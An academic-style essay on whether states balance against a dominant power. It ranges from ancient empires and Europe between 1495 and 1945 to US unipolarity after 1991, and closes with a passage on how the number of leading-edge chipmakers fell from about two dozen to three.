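In the companion volume, Kaufman and colleagues count a participant as a separate actor if it acts on its own in dealings with others, especially if it has its own armed forces. They classify a system as hierarchic, meaning that one actor stands above the rest, once a single state dominates most of it politically and militarily. They don't require total control, because even the Roman Empire bordered on Parthia and the German tribes, and under a stricter test, every system in history would count as anarchic.

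Threatened states in these systems often tried to balance, but not reliably enough to prevent hegemony. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that systems of states have no general tendency toward balance. Their cases don't establish a law of hegemony either, since the Greeks stopped Persia and Assyria's dominance ended in its complete destruction.

### Why balancing failed

The collective-action problem explains part of this record. The neighbours of a state seeking hegemony have the most reason to resist, but they may accept a mild form of it if they are badly outmatched. Even a successful coalition does not change the underlying distribution of power, because its members keep separate governments and armies. Kaufman and colleagues expect coalitions of city-states and tribes to fall apart over time when they face an empire larger than any single member, so the best protection is other empires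 of similar size.

A state seeking dominance can also divide a single enemy from within. In ancient India, the Vajjian confederacy, a league of republics on the Ganges plain, blocked the expansion of the kingdom of Magadha. According to Buddhist tradition, Magadha's king sent a minister who posed as an exile and spent about three years turning the confederacy's leaders against one another, until they would no longer assemble to defend their city. The story may be legend, but it resembles Qin's well-documented bribery of officials in Zhao and Wei.

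States often could not tell which of several ambitious powers was the real threat. If all great powers would like to dominate, resisting one may help another. The risk is greatest when an established hegemon faces a challenger, because weakening the hegemon can let the challenger take its place. Something similar happened in Mexico, where the people of Tlaxcala had held out for decades against the Aztecs, who surrounded them. In 1519 the Tlaxcalans fought a small Spanish force under Hernán Cortés, then allied with it. Together they destroyed the Aztec capital two years later, and Spain ended up ruling both peoples. Like the Greeks, the Tlaxcalans had good reason to fear the nearer power but knew little about how strong the distant one was.

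### What limited hegemony

Kaufman and colleagues argue that administrative capacity limited the growth of empires more than balancing did. This capacity is how much territory a ruler can tax, supply and govern. Better methods of government and faster communications increase it, and a system can change quickly when one state finds such a method first. Assyria conquered Babylonia but never found a lasting way to rule it, and its control there kept changing in form and strength. The Maurya empire covered most of the Indian subcontinent under Ashoka and broke up within about fifty years of his death in 232 BC.

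Expansion also brought empires new opponents, because absorbing one set of neighbours created another and the pressure gave tribes beyond the frontier a reason to organise as states. The Medes of western Iran were on the edge of Assyria's world before they helped to destroy Assyria. This resembles Dehio's explanation of why Europe stayed divided among several powers, but outsiders can also end a balance. Rome entered the Greek system and Spain entered the American one, and each became the hegemon. Outsiders preserve a balance only if they are unable or unwilling to take over the system.

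Geography had no consistent effect on whether one power came to dominate. The Aegean and the Hellespont, the strait between Europe and Asia Minor, hindered Persia's advance into Greece, but the Romans moved troops and supplies across the whole Mediterranean. A sea was a barrier to states that could not reliably ship and supply an army across it. Independent cities flourished both in the mountains of Greece and on the plains of Mesopotamia.

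### How far the cases count against the theory

Seven systems are too few to show how often balances last, and they are not a random sample. Historians know most about ancient systems that produced great empires, because empires left records and later rulers preserved their memory, so the sample may lean towards hegemony. Kaufman and colleagues tried to correct for this by also using a larger dataset, which covers most of known international history and counts the decades spent under each type of system. This change of unit matters a great deal, since China before 221 BC counts as one hegemony when classified by how it ended but contributes more than thirty decades of balance when measured by time. Selection is less of a problem for the narrower conclusion that balances do not always last, because a few clear failures are enough to refute a claim about all systems.

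Classifying loose hegemony is a more serious difficulty. Korea and Vietnam sent tribute to China and accepted its formal superiority, yet they had their own kings, taxes and armies, and Vietnam drove out a Chinese occupation in the 1420s. A test of whether states balance against the strongest can fairly count such a system as a failure of balance. But several states survived in East Asia for some six centuries, so the case also shows that states can remain separate without a balance of power. David Kang, who wrote the East Asian study, explains the system's stability by China's size, the benefits of trade, and shared ideas about rank. The Mediterranean after 188 BC also had several kingdoms that obeyed Rome but governed themselves, though Rome eventually absorbed them all.

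Defenders of balance-of-power theory can reply that hegemony only interrupts the balance, since Assyria and the Mauryas did fall. But Waltz did not say how soon a balance must return, and an eventual one would have come too late for Rhodes or Wei. Others restrict the theory to systems of neighbouring land powers, where armies can reach one another without crossing a sea. Kaufman and colleagues answer that most of the systems they studied were of this kind most of the time. Assyria, Magadha and Qin all rose among neighbours who could march against them.

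Nexon's weak version of the theory does not predict balance, so it is easier to reconcile with these cases. But he notes in his post on Duck of Minerva that theorists of hegemony also believe that anarchy makes states care about relative power, so that claim gives no reason to prefer one school over the other. A better defence is that conquest was unusually profitable in the farming societies that Gilpin described, and is less so elsewhere. That would explain why so many ancient balances failed, but it makes the balance of power depend on how much a conqueror can extract.

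## Europe, 1495 to 1945: repeated bids for dominance that failed

Europe fits balance-of-power theory better than any other case. In 1495 several states formed a league to drive a French army out of Italy, and over the next 450 years no ruler dominated the continent for more than a few years at a time. Prospect's *The 500 year war*, a review of Brendan Simms's history of Europe, quotes him as saying that the fundamental issue was always whether a single force would unite or dominate the continent. Simms places Germany at the centre of this struggle because of its economic and military potential. The reviewer objects that until the nineteenth century Germany was a patchwork of small states that stronger neighbours fought over.

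### Four bids for dominance

The Habsburgs acquired most of their power by marriage, so their rivals had no early campaign of conquest to resist. By 1519 Charles V had inherited Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and southern Italy, and the German princes had elected him Holy Roman Emperor. France fought him for most of his reign, with help from the Ottoman sultan, whose armies threatened Austria from the east. Protestant princes in Germany rebelled, and in 1552 some of them allied with France. Charles abdicated a few years later. His brother Ferdinand kept Austria and became emperor, while his son Philip II took Spain, the Netherlands and the Italian lands. Philip's Spain was still the strongest state in Europe, but it fought the Dutch, English, French and Ottomans at various times and repeatedly defaulted on its debts. Debt and the division of the inheritance did much to end the Habsburg bid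 for dominance, which no single coalition defeated.

Louis XIV of France faced coalitions closer to those described in textbooks, though they took time to form. When he attacked the Dutch in 1672, England was on his side. It joined the coalition against him only after the Dutch leader William of Orange became its king in 1689. In 1701 England, the Dutch and Austria formed a new alliance to prevent France from controlling Spain and its empire, which Louis's grandson had just inherited. By 1709 France was nearly bankrupt and suffering from famine. Then in 1711 the allies' own candidate for the Spanish throne unexpectedly inherited Austria, so an allied victory would have recreated the empire of Charles V. The British government, already tired of the war, made peace in 1713. Louis's grandson kept Spain but gave up his claim to the French throne. Britain turned away from its allies once they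 threatened to become too strong, as the theory predicts.

Napoleon came much closer to success. Britain joined or financed one coalition after another, but he beat Austria in 1805, Prussia in 1806 and Russia in 1807. By 1810 he controlled most of Europe west of Russia. His invasion of Russia in 1812 destroyed most of his army, and Prussia and Austria, which had both sent troops to help him, changed sides. In 1813 Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria all fought France together for the first time. That coalition defeated him, but it became possible only because he had lost an army in Russia, a vast country at the edge of the European system.

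Germany tried twice to dominate Europe in the twentieth century. From 1914 it fought Russia, France and Britain. It forced Russia out of the war by March 1918, but the United States had joined its enemies the year before. Balancing largely failed against the second attempt. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, France fell in six weeks in 1940, and Italy, Hungary and Romania sided with Germany, which was winning. Britain was the only great power still fighting Germany. The Soviet Union entered the war in June 1941 because Hitler invaded it. The United States was already arming Britain, but it entered the war only in December, after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it.

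These events support Dehio's view that powers on the margins kept any one state from ruling Europe. Britain, Russia and the United States did not subjugate Europe themselves, as Rome had subjugated the Greeks. Britain had a small army and little wish to rule on the continent. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union arrived together, and each kept the other from dominating all of Europe. The balance had prevented a single empire, but by then none of the European states that had competed since 1495 could match either of these two powers.

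### The level at which alliances formed

The famous wars might be exceptions that historians remember because a coalition won. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson therefore studied the whole period in *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005). They measured the leading state's share of the great powers' military strength on land, and tested whether the others were more likely to ally against it when that share was high. The great powers showed a strong tendency to form alliances against the leader when its share exceeded roughly a third, and little tendency otherwise. Levy and Thompson's *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) summarises the result as great powers balancing against land powers that approached hegemony but not against weaker leaders.

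A coalition that forms when the leader has a third of the total strength has a margin for error, because the other states together are twice as strong as the leader and some can stay out without dooming the rest. Once the leader has half, all the others must join just to equal it. Qin reached half of its system's territory without ever facing all six rivals at once. The comparison is loose because territory and armies are different measures, but it shows why the timing of a coalition can matter as much as whether one forms.

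The finding rests on five centuries of data but only a handful of serious bids for dominance, and the years within one long war are hardly independent of each other. Armies also grow once a war has begun, so a large French army and a coalition against France may both result from the same war.

Counts of alliances may understate how well balancing works, because no coalition forms against a state that is deterred from bidding for dominance. Hui quotes Levy's argument that the prospect of a blocking coalition deters some ambitious states before they start.

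Levy and Thompson argue in their 2007 paper that Europe had distinctive arrangements over these centuries, and that the patterns they found probably do not extend to other systems. The ancient cases support that caution. The arrival of nuclear deterrence in 1945 also supports it, because the size of a state's army then became a poorer guide to which other states it could conquer.

### Why few states combined against the leading navy

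Britain dominated the seas for much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as the Dutch had for part of the seventeenth, yet neither faced coalitions like those against Louis XIV or Napoleon. Levy and Thompson tested this difference in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* by comparing alliances within Europe with those in what they call the global maritime system, where power depends on navies and overseas trade. They found that balancing was frequent in Europe but much rarer at sea. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

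Their explanation is based on what armies and navies can do to another great power. In a passage from the article reproduced in *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a post on the conservative blog American Power, they point out that a large army can cross a frontier, occupy land, depose a government and impose a new social order. A navy can do very little of this without an army to land. Sea powers mostly want access to markets, and other states may resent the terms of trade without fearing for their existence. In 1915 the writer Norman Angell asked why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", and answered that only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

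States could also gain from siding with the leading naval power, which could help them against a threatening neighbour and make them richer through trade. Britain mainly wanted to stop any one state from gathering enough of the continent's resources to challenge it at sea. So for Austria or Prussia, an alliance with the strongest naval power was often a way of balancing against the strongest army.

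Continental states may also have lacked the means to challenge Britain at sea. In his Oxford thesis, *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, Mathias Frendem (2016) argues that threatening an island power requires heavy spending on ships, which continental states can seldom afford while they must guard against one another on land. In his account, Britain tried to keep them on guard against one another by promising support to some and threatening others, so that no strong coalition formed against it.

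The American War of Independence suggests that Frendem is at least partly right. France joined the war against Britain in 1778, Spain joined in 1779, and Britain declared war on the Dutch in 1780. France had no major land war in Europe, so it could spend its money on its fleet. The coalition helped the thirteen colonies win independence from Britain. Fear of the leading navy evidently could produce a coalition when land rivalries did not interfere, although revenge for earlier defeats was also a motive.

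A study of alliances also misses states that balance by building up their own forces, as Germany tried to do against Britain with the naval programme it began in 1898. Levy and Thompson's argument concerns threats to other great powers, but sea power harmed others too, as when Britain conquered most of India during the same period.

### Schroeder's objection

The historian Paul Schroeder thought political scientists had mistaken the coalitions of 1701 and 1813 for normal behaviour. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994) he examined how European states responded to threats between 1648 and 1945, and found that balancing was relatively uncommon and often a last resort. Many states, especially small ones, tried *hiding*, which meant ignoring the threat, declaring neutrality or withdrawing into isolation until the danger passed. Others joined the stronger side. Some tried *transcending*,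 his term for rising above the contest through shared rules and institutions. The small German states, for example, appealed to the laws of the Holy Roman Empire, and after 1815 the great powers settled many disputes at joint conferences.

Schroeder's best evidence comes from the wars against Napoleon. Prussia stayed neutral from 1795 to 1806, Russia became France's ally in 1807, and the Austrian emperor gave his daughter to Napoleon in marriage in 1810. Every major continental power spent years avoiding conflict with France or helping it. He thinks they fought again mainly because Napoleon kept breaking his agreements and left them no tolerable way to live with him, so a more restrained conqueror might have kept what he had won.

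Some of this behaviour was greedy. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), the political scientist Randall Schweller argues that states often join the stronger side because they hope to gain something, even when nobody threatens them. He disputes Waltz's view that in international politics "success leads to failure" because excessive power provokes opposition. Napoleon rewarded the rulers of Bavaria and Württemberg with land and royal titles, and he gave Prussia the British king's German territory of Hanover. Hui notes that such choices produce positive feedback, because each state that joins the leader makes it stronger and gives the next state more reason to join.

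Frendem adds a reason unrelated to greed. A state has to worry about its neighbours as well as a possible hegemon, and these dangers can call for opposite policies. If it sends its army against the hegemon, a hostile neighbour may attack it or make its own deal with the hegemon. If it joins the hegemon, it is safer from the neighbour but makes hegemony more likely. Frendem predicts that each state will choose the less risky course, and mix the two when both are dangerous. Austria and Prussia, rivals since 1740, show how this could help a conqueror. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805 while Prussia stayed out of the war, then defeated Prussia in 1806 while Austria stayed out.

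Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman gave one of several realist replies to Schroeder in *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995). They objected that he defined balancing too narrowly and that the theory does not require every threatened state to balance all the time. This saves the theory from his examples, but if hiding, joining and resisting are all compatible with it, the theory is little help in predicting what states will do.

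Replying in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer agrees that great powers prefer to leave others to resist a threat ("buck-passing"). He expects them to combine only when the strongest state has become too powerful for its neighbours to contain without help. That explains why coalitions came late, and it fits Levy and Thompson's threshold. It also means that the threatened states' survival depends on whether enough opponents are left by the time they act. The argument leaves out small states, since their help would seldom decide the outcome.

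Schroeder's findings can be reconciled with those of Levy and Thompson. Coalitions can often form when one state grows very strong, even if most of their members spent the preceding years avoiding the fight. But Schroeder does undermine the idea that European states reliably recognised a common danger and met it together. They did not do so in 1807 or in 1940, and much then depended on what the conqueror decided to do next.

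### Mountains, coasts and farmland

If Europe's coalitions were this unreliable, something else may have kept the continent divided. Hui, comparing Europe with China, argues that Europe's rulers were too weak to make conquest worthwhile. The historian Walter Scheidel looks further back, estimating in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the Roman Empire at its height ruled around four-fifths of Europe's population, while no later state ruled much more than about a fifth of it for long. When Charles V was born, Europe had gone a thousand years without an empire on the Roman scale.

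Scheidel attributes much of Europe's lasting division to geography. Mountain ranges and long coastlines divide Europe into several fertile regions, none of which dominates the others. Most of Europe also lies far from the steppe, the grassland that runs from Ukraine to Mongolia. In China, raids by mounted nomads encouraged the northern states to build large armies and the administration to supply them, and most of the dynasties that unified the country came from the north. Western Europe seldom faced that pressure. It had also lost the Roman system of central taxation, and power had passed to local lords, the church and the towns.

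Scheidel tests the argument with counterfactuals. For each of several would-be empires, from the eastern Roman emperor Justinian's in the sixth century to Napoleon's, he asks how much of history would have had to be different for it to dominate Europe as Rome had done. He concludes that a small change would not have been enough in any of these cases. Such counterfactuals depend heavily on the historian's judgement, and Rome is an awkward exception to the argument, because it built its empire despite the same mountains and coasts. Scheidel answers that Rome benefited from conditions that did not recur, including mass conscription, command of the Mediterranean and the weak organisation of many of its neighbours.

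Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng used a simulation to test Jared Diamond's geographic argument in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). Diamond proposed that broken terrain kept Europe divided while China's more connected land favoured unity. The model divides the map into small hexagonal cells, each of which begins as an independent state. It uses data on each cell's ruggedness, climate and capacity to produce food.

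The simulation then runs in rounds. Conflict may break out between neighbouring cells that belong to different states, and is more likely where the land is productive. Each side's strength is the total productivity of its cells, so a state that wins land becomes stronger in its next war. The stronger side is more likely to take the contested cell. Mountains, sea crossings and harsh climates make it more likely that neither side wins. Cells can also break away from their state.

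In this model, China tends to come under one state, while Europe tends to remain divided among several. To find out why, the economists removed one feature at a time. China still unified and Europe stayed divided when they removed the effect of terrain but kept the differences in farmland, and also when they made all land equally productive but kept the terrain. Either feature alone is therefore enough to produce the contrast. Farmland matters because northern China has a large, continuous area of productive land, and whoever wins it has a base from which to take the rest of China. Europe's best land is more scattered.

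The economic historian Philip Hoffman had argued against Diamond that China is more mountainous than Europe. The simulation suggests that the position of mountains matters more than their number. A range between two fertile regions protects each from the other, while a range around the edge of one large plain does little to divide it. This helps explain why geography had no consistent effect in the ancient cases, since counting mountains or seas would not show where they lie.

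In its basic form the model has no alliances and its states do not plan, yet it still produces a divided Europe. The survival of many European states is therefore not in itself evidence that balancing worked. But the model cannot show that balancing was unimportant. It shows only that geography would be enough to keep Europe divided if wars followed the model's simple rules, and real wars also depended on taxation, weapons and the skill of commanders. Its results match history less well in Africa and the Americas. Because terrain hardly changes over a few thousand years, the model explains long-run tendencies better than particular events, such as Rome's empire or the centuries in which China was divided.

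Geography also protected some parts of Europe much better than others. Neither the Alps nor the Rhine stopped Napoleon, and Hitler's armies reached the Atlantic in weeks. The barriers that held were the English Channel and Russia's long distances, and each protected a great power.

### Fewer states, and the partition of Poland

While the great powers kept one another from ruling Europe, most of its other states disappeared. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Germany alone had some 300 territories in the eighteenth century. Napoleon's reorganisation abolished most of them, and the victors of 1815, who claimed to be restoring the balance of power, left 39 states. Prussia had unified most of these by 1871. Over the same centuries the number of great powers stayed at around five or six.

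Poland was by far the largest state to disappear, and it disappeared because three great powers wanted to avoid fighting one another. In 1770 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire and seemed likely to take territory on the Danube. Austria feared this and threatened to intervene. Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, did not want to be drawn into a war between Russia and Austria, and he had long wanted the Polish land that separated two parts of his kingdom. He promoted a settlement in which Russia would give up its claims on the Danube and all three powers would take land from Poland.

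For example, suppose Russia, Austria and Prussia have strengths of 6, 5 and 4, and Poland has 3. If Russia alone takes Poland, its strength rises to 9, equal to the other two combined. If the three divide Poland equally, they end at 7, 6 and 5. Poland no longer exists, but the gaps between the other three are unchanged, so none has a new reason to fear another.

In practice they needed three partitions. In the first, in 1772, Poland lost nearly a third of its territory and more than a third of its people. Russia took the most land, Austria the most people, and Prussia a small but valuable strip that joined its provinces and gave it control of Poland's main trade route to the sea.

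Poland could not resist, partly because its army was tiny and a single member of its parliament could block legislation. Russia and Prussia had agreed in 1764 to preserve the constitution that allowed this. In 1791 the Poles adopted a new one that abolished the veto and strengthened the government, a reform much like those Hui calls self-strengthening. The reform gave Poland's neighbours a reason to act before it could succeed, and Russia invaded the next year. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790 but refused to honour it, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. After a Polish uprising in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what remained.

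The partitions also weakened the resistance to France. Prussia was fighting the French revolutionary armies on the Rhine, but it moved troops east to secure its share of Poland, and in April 1795 it made peace with France and left the coalition. Austria had received nothing in the 1793 partition and trusted Prussia even less than before. All three powers were careful to keep the balance with their neighbours, and this helped France, which was about to overrun the continent.

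Frendem uses Poland to show that a threat from neighbours can be as deadly as a threat from a hegemon. Three empires divided Poland even though no single state had become dominant. The Poles regained an independent state only in 1918, when all three empires had collapsed, and in 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union divided it again.

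## The United States after 1991: a leading power that few states balanced against

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States gained a larger lead over the other great powers than any modern state before it. Balance-of-power theorists expected this lead to be brief. The political scientist Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would make the system multipolar between 2000 and 2010. Waltz argued in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) that other powers, alone or together, would bring American power into balance. In 2000 he named the candidates as China, Japan, the European Union (or a coalition led by Germany) and, in the more distant future, Russia. He added that dominant states tend to weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad.

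Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, took the opposite view, arguing that unipolarity was durable and peaceful and that the main danger to it was an American withdrawal from world affairs. He wrote that for many decades no state was likely to match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power, in a passage that Nuno Monteiro quotes in *Unrest Assured* (2011).

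No great powers formed a military alliance against the United States in the years after 1991. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne conceded that his and Waltz's predictions had been wrong, though he still thought their reasoning was right. He thought they had overlooked the internal problems of Russia, China, Germany and Japan, and the pressure on these states to side with the United States as well as against it. They had also missed that an established hegemon is harder to balance against than a rising one. European states could watch a conqueror grow and combine before he became too strong, but the American lead appeared almost at once because the only rival had collapsed.

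### The threshold argument

Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks think that balancing stops working once the strongest state's share of the system's power passes some threshold, because each member of an opposing coalition would then lose more than it could expect to gain. In Layne's account of their case, a very large lead also worsens the collective-action problem. No other state is strong enough to attract allies and protect them while a coalition forms, so the leader can single out and punish whichever state moves first.

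Suppose the leader has a strength of 50 and six other states have 10 each. A coalition of all six has 60 and outmatches the leader. If one state stays neutral, each side has 50, and if one joins the leader, the coalition has 50 against 60. The coalition can therefore win only if all six take part. Any four would outmatch a leader with a strength of 30.

Now suppose that stopping the leader is worth 4 to each state, that joining the coalition costs 1 in arms and lost trade, and that the leader inflicts a further loss of 3 on each member if the coalition fails. A state that joins gains 3 if the other five also join, and loses 4 if any of them does not. If each of the five is 90 per cent likely to join, independently of the rest, the chance that all five join is 59 per cent, and joining is barely worthwhile. If each is only 80 per cent likely to join, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and a state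 that joins loses 1.7 on average.

Against the leader with 30, a state that joins the coalition needs only three of the other five to join too. If each is 80 per cent likely to join, the chance that at least three do is 94 per cent, and the state can expect to gain 2.6. It would do slightly better by staying out, with an expected gain of 2.9, because the others may well win without it. States are therefore tempted to pass the buck against the weaker leader, but the coalition can survive if some do. Against the leader with 50, no state can gain by passing the buck, because the coalition needs every member. The difficulty there is trust, since the leader only has to persuade one state to stay out.

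The argument is weaker when a rival grows on its own. If one of the six increases its strength from 10 to 35, it needs only two allies to outmatch the leader, and it can give them some protection.

The real distribution of economic power was once very close to this example. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) compares the United States with six other major powers: China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. In 2006 the United States produced 46 per cent of the group's combined GDP and accounted for about two-thirds of its military spending. Its military spending was only about 4 per cent of its own GDP, compared with nearly 10 per cent at the height of the Cold War, so it could have spent much more if a coalition had formed against it.

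But Japan, Germany, France and Britain were American allies. China and Russia, the two that were not, together had less than 13 per cent of the group's GDP. Japan spent 1 per cent of its GDP on defence and Germany 1.4 per cent. States that feared the United States but thought they could not match it might also have spent little, but they would probably have been less willing to host American troops. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, whom Layne cites, concluded that the major powers had the means to form a coalition but no reason to do so.

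### Distance, intentions and soft balancing

Stephen Walt, another realist, argues that states balance against threats rather than power alone. They judge a threat by another state's strength, nearness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. The United States is an ocean away from the other major powers, which are close together and worry more about one another, much as continental states did when Britain was the dominant naval power. Waltz quotes a European diplomat who could accept American leadership of Europe but not leadership by another European country.

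Distance had also made Rome look safe to the Greek states, but it only partly explains why few states balanced against the United States, because the country kept large forces in Western Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf. Its conduct may have mattered more. John Ikenberry points out that it often acted through institutions in which its allies had a say, and T. V. Paul that it defended existing borders and did not need other states' land to become richer or stronger. Conquest had made Qin and Rome richer and stronger, so their neighbours had good reason to expect more of it, while Germany and Japan had much less reason to expect an American invasion.

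Layne objects that three of Walt's four components of threat closely track military power. He also thinks relying on a dominant state's good intentions is dangerous, because a state that misjudges them has no other great power to turn to. Waltz similarly thought American policy would become capricious without a serious enemy to discipline it. These are sound reasons for worry, but for many years the allies did not respond by arming or looking for new partners.

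Robert Pape argued in 2005 that states were resisting the United States through what he called *soft balancing*. They used diplomacy, international institutions and international law to restrain it and make its actions look illegitimate. In 2003, France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and Turkey refused to let American troops attack from its territory, but the United States invaded anyway. Brooks and Wohlforth, among others, criticized the idea. Soft balancing is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement over policy, and even when it succeeds, it leaves the distribution of power unchanged.

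Layne proposed another category, *leash-slipping*, in which states that do not fear an American attack build up their forces so they can act independently. The European Union's plan for a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops might count, although Waltz noted that a similar resolve after the 1991 Gulf War had produced few results. Layne is right that the absence of new great powers does not prove that no state tried to balance. But if every complaint and independent defence plan counts as balancing, the claim that states balance becomes almost impossible to refute.

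### Nuclear weapons and survival without parity

Nuclear weapons give weaker states a way to survive that Wei and Macedon did not have. A state has a *second-strike* force if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back. Such a force can deter even a much stronger state from trying to conquer it, so its owner does not have to match the leader's army, alone or with allies. Waltz estimated in 2000 that China had only five to seven missiles able to reach almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. He doubted that the United States would attack these missiles and risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego if a few survived.

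Monteiro classifies states partly by whether they can deter the United States. His "major powers" cannot project force across the world as the United States can, but they have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He lists China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom, all of which have nuclear weapons. North Korea is far poorer and weaker than China, but both can deter an invasion. "Minor powers" cannot deter the United States, which invaded one of them, Iraq, in 2003.

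Nuclear deterrence helps keep several independent states in a system, because the leader cannot absorb states that have it. Those states also have less reason to balance against the leader, since they can survive without doing so, and this may prolong its advantage. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro (2014) therefore thinks American preponderance could last, but he expects it to bring frequent wars. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. He thinks its preponderance can last only if it accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. A state that is safe from invasion may still arm if it thinks the leader is trying to keep it poor.

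This protection lasts only while the leader cannot destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival uses them. Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States had some chance of doing this to Russia, which had far more warheads than China. If a leader could do it reliably, its rivals would be almost as exposed as states without nuclear weapons.

### China's rise and the dispute over polarity

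The main challenge to the American lead has come from China's growth. Chinese military spending was about 9 per cent of the American level in 2006, based on figures from Ikenberry and colleagues, and about 15 per cent in 2009, based on those in the later book version. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025) reports a 2024 estimate by the political scientist Jennifer Lind of about a third. These estimates are not strictly comparable, but they show a clear rise.

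This looks like internal balancing, though part of it would probably have happened without an American lead to oppose. China had ample reason to become richer, and Waltz expected it to become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competent. Layne thought it was also pursuing *economic prebalancing*, closing the economic and technological gap first and postponing an arms build-up that might provoke the leader. That is plausible but hard to test, since a government that cared only about prosperity would have behaved much the same at first. The growth of China's armed forces is better evidence of balancing.

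Scholars disagree about whether China's growth has ended unipolarity. Toft distinguishes three positions, which rest on different tests of what makes a great power:

| The system now | Some who hold this view | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | Brooks and Wohlforth, Michael Beckley | Can any state compete with the United States as a peer? |
| Bipolar | Lind, Øystein Tunsjø | Does a state have the economic and military weight of a great power relative to the leader? |
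| Multipolar | Mearsheimer | Does a state have the actual military capability of a great power? |

Lind compared the states that historians agree were great powers with the leading state of their time, then used the resulting range to assess today's states. China's GDP is 133 per cent of America's when adjusted for price differences, and 42 per cent on a measure that also gives weight to income per person. These figures and its military spending put China well within the historical range. Russia has about as many soldiers as the United States but only a fifth of its GDP and less than 9 per cent of its military spending, and Lind concludes that it falls short. Mearsheimer counts Russia as a great power, along with the United States and China.

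Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2016 that China had risen above Germany, Japan and Russia but was nowhere near a peer of the United States. It lagged much further behind the leader in technology than past challengers had, and it had a larger military gap to close. They also thought modern weapons had become too complex for a state to turn wealth into military power as quickly as before. Lind's method does not capture technology well, as Toft admits, so this objection has some force.

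But Tunsjø finds that China is closer to the United States in overall capabilities than the Soviet Union was during the Cold War, so anyone who calls the Cold War bipolar needs a reason not to call the present system bipolar. Lind finds that weaker great powers competed intensely with the leader without equalling it. Her test is more useful for judging whether rivalry persists, because a state can be strong enough to prevent domination long before it can win a contest for leadership. The dispute is partly about labels, and Brooks and Wohlforth themselves consider polarity too blunt for measuring gradual change.

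### How the predictions have fared

Layne's forecast did not come true by its deadline. In 2009 the United States still accounted for 42 per cent of the seven major powers' GDP and 63 per cent of their military spending, according to Ikenberry and colleagues. Later forecasts of multipolarity have not done much better. *Understanding America's Contested Primacy* (Edelman 2010) quotes a 2008 US National Intelligence Council report that predicted a multipolar world by 2025. In 2025 scholars still disagreed about whether the world was unipolar, bipolar or multipolar.

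Wohlforth's prediction was clearly the better one for the first two decades after 1991, but the later record is more mixed. If Toft is right that the system became bipolar in the late 2010s, unipolarity lasted nearly thirty years. That is long for a condition Waltz called the least durable, but short of the "many decades" Wohlforth expected from 1999. Wohlforth was also too confident that no state would match the United States in any element of power, since China's economy is already larger by one standard measure. His claim that other states would not combine against the leader has held up much better.

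Waltz gave no date for the return of a rival, so the long wait for one does not refute him. Of his candidates, only China passes Lind's test. Japan has not acquired the nuclear weapons he expected, and the European Union still has no unified army. He was right that a new great power would rise in Asia, but China rose mainly through its own growth, and most of the other large economies remained allied to the United States.

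## Leading-edge chipmaking: from about two dozen firms to three

Waltz compared states under anarchy to firms in a market, but a firm can drop out of a market without anyone attacking it. Around 2002, about 25 companies had a factory that could make the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations rather than store its data. By 2020 only three did: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most of the others are still in business, but they left the leading edge because they could not expect to earn back the cost of the next factory.

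### Who dropped out, and when

Chipmaking advances in generations called *nodes*, each of which fits more transistors into the same area. Names such as "130 nm" (nanometres) once described the size of features on the chip, but by about 2017 they had become marketing labels. Each node needs a new or heavily re-equipped factory, called a *fab*.

The counts below come from WikiChip's online reference page *Technology Node*. The American industry association put the price of a next-generation fab at about $7 billion in 2017, and Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, report that it had risen by 11 per cent a year for 25 years. The costs in the last column are rough projections that apply that rate backwards and forwards from the 2017 figure.

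| Node | Year | Firms | Dropped out since the previous node | Cost of a fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 27 | | $1.3bn |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 19 | Analog Devices, Atmel, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, ON Semiconductor, Rohm, Sanyo | $1.6bn |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 | Cypress, Freescale, Infineon, Sharp, SkyWater, Sony | $2.0bn |
| 45/40 nm | 2007 | 14 | None | $2.5bn |
| 32/28 nm | 2009 | 10 | Fujitsu, Renesas, Texas Instruments, Toshiba | $3.0bn |
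| 22/20 nm | 2012 | 6 | HLMC, Panasonic, STMicroelectronics (SMIC skipped this node) | $4.2bn |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 6 | IBM | $5.1bn |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 3 | GlobalFoundries, SMIC, UMC | $6.3bn |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3, later joined by SMIC | None | $7.8bn |
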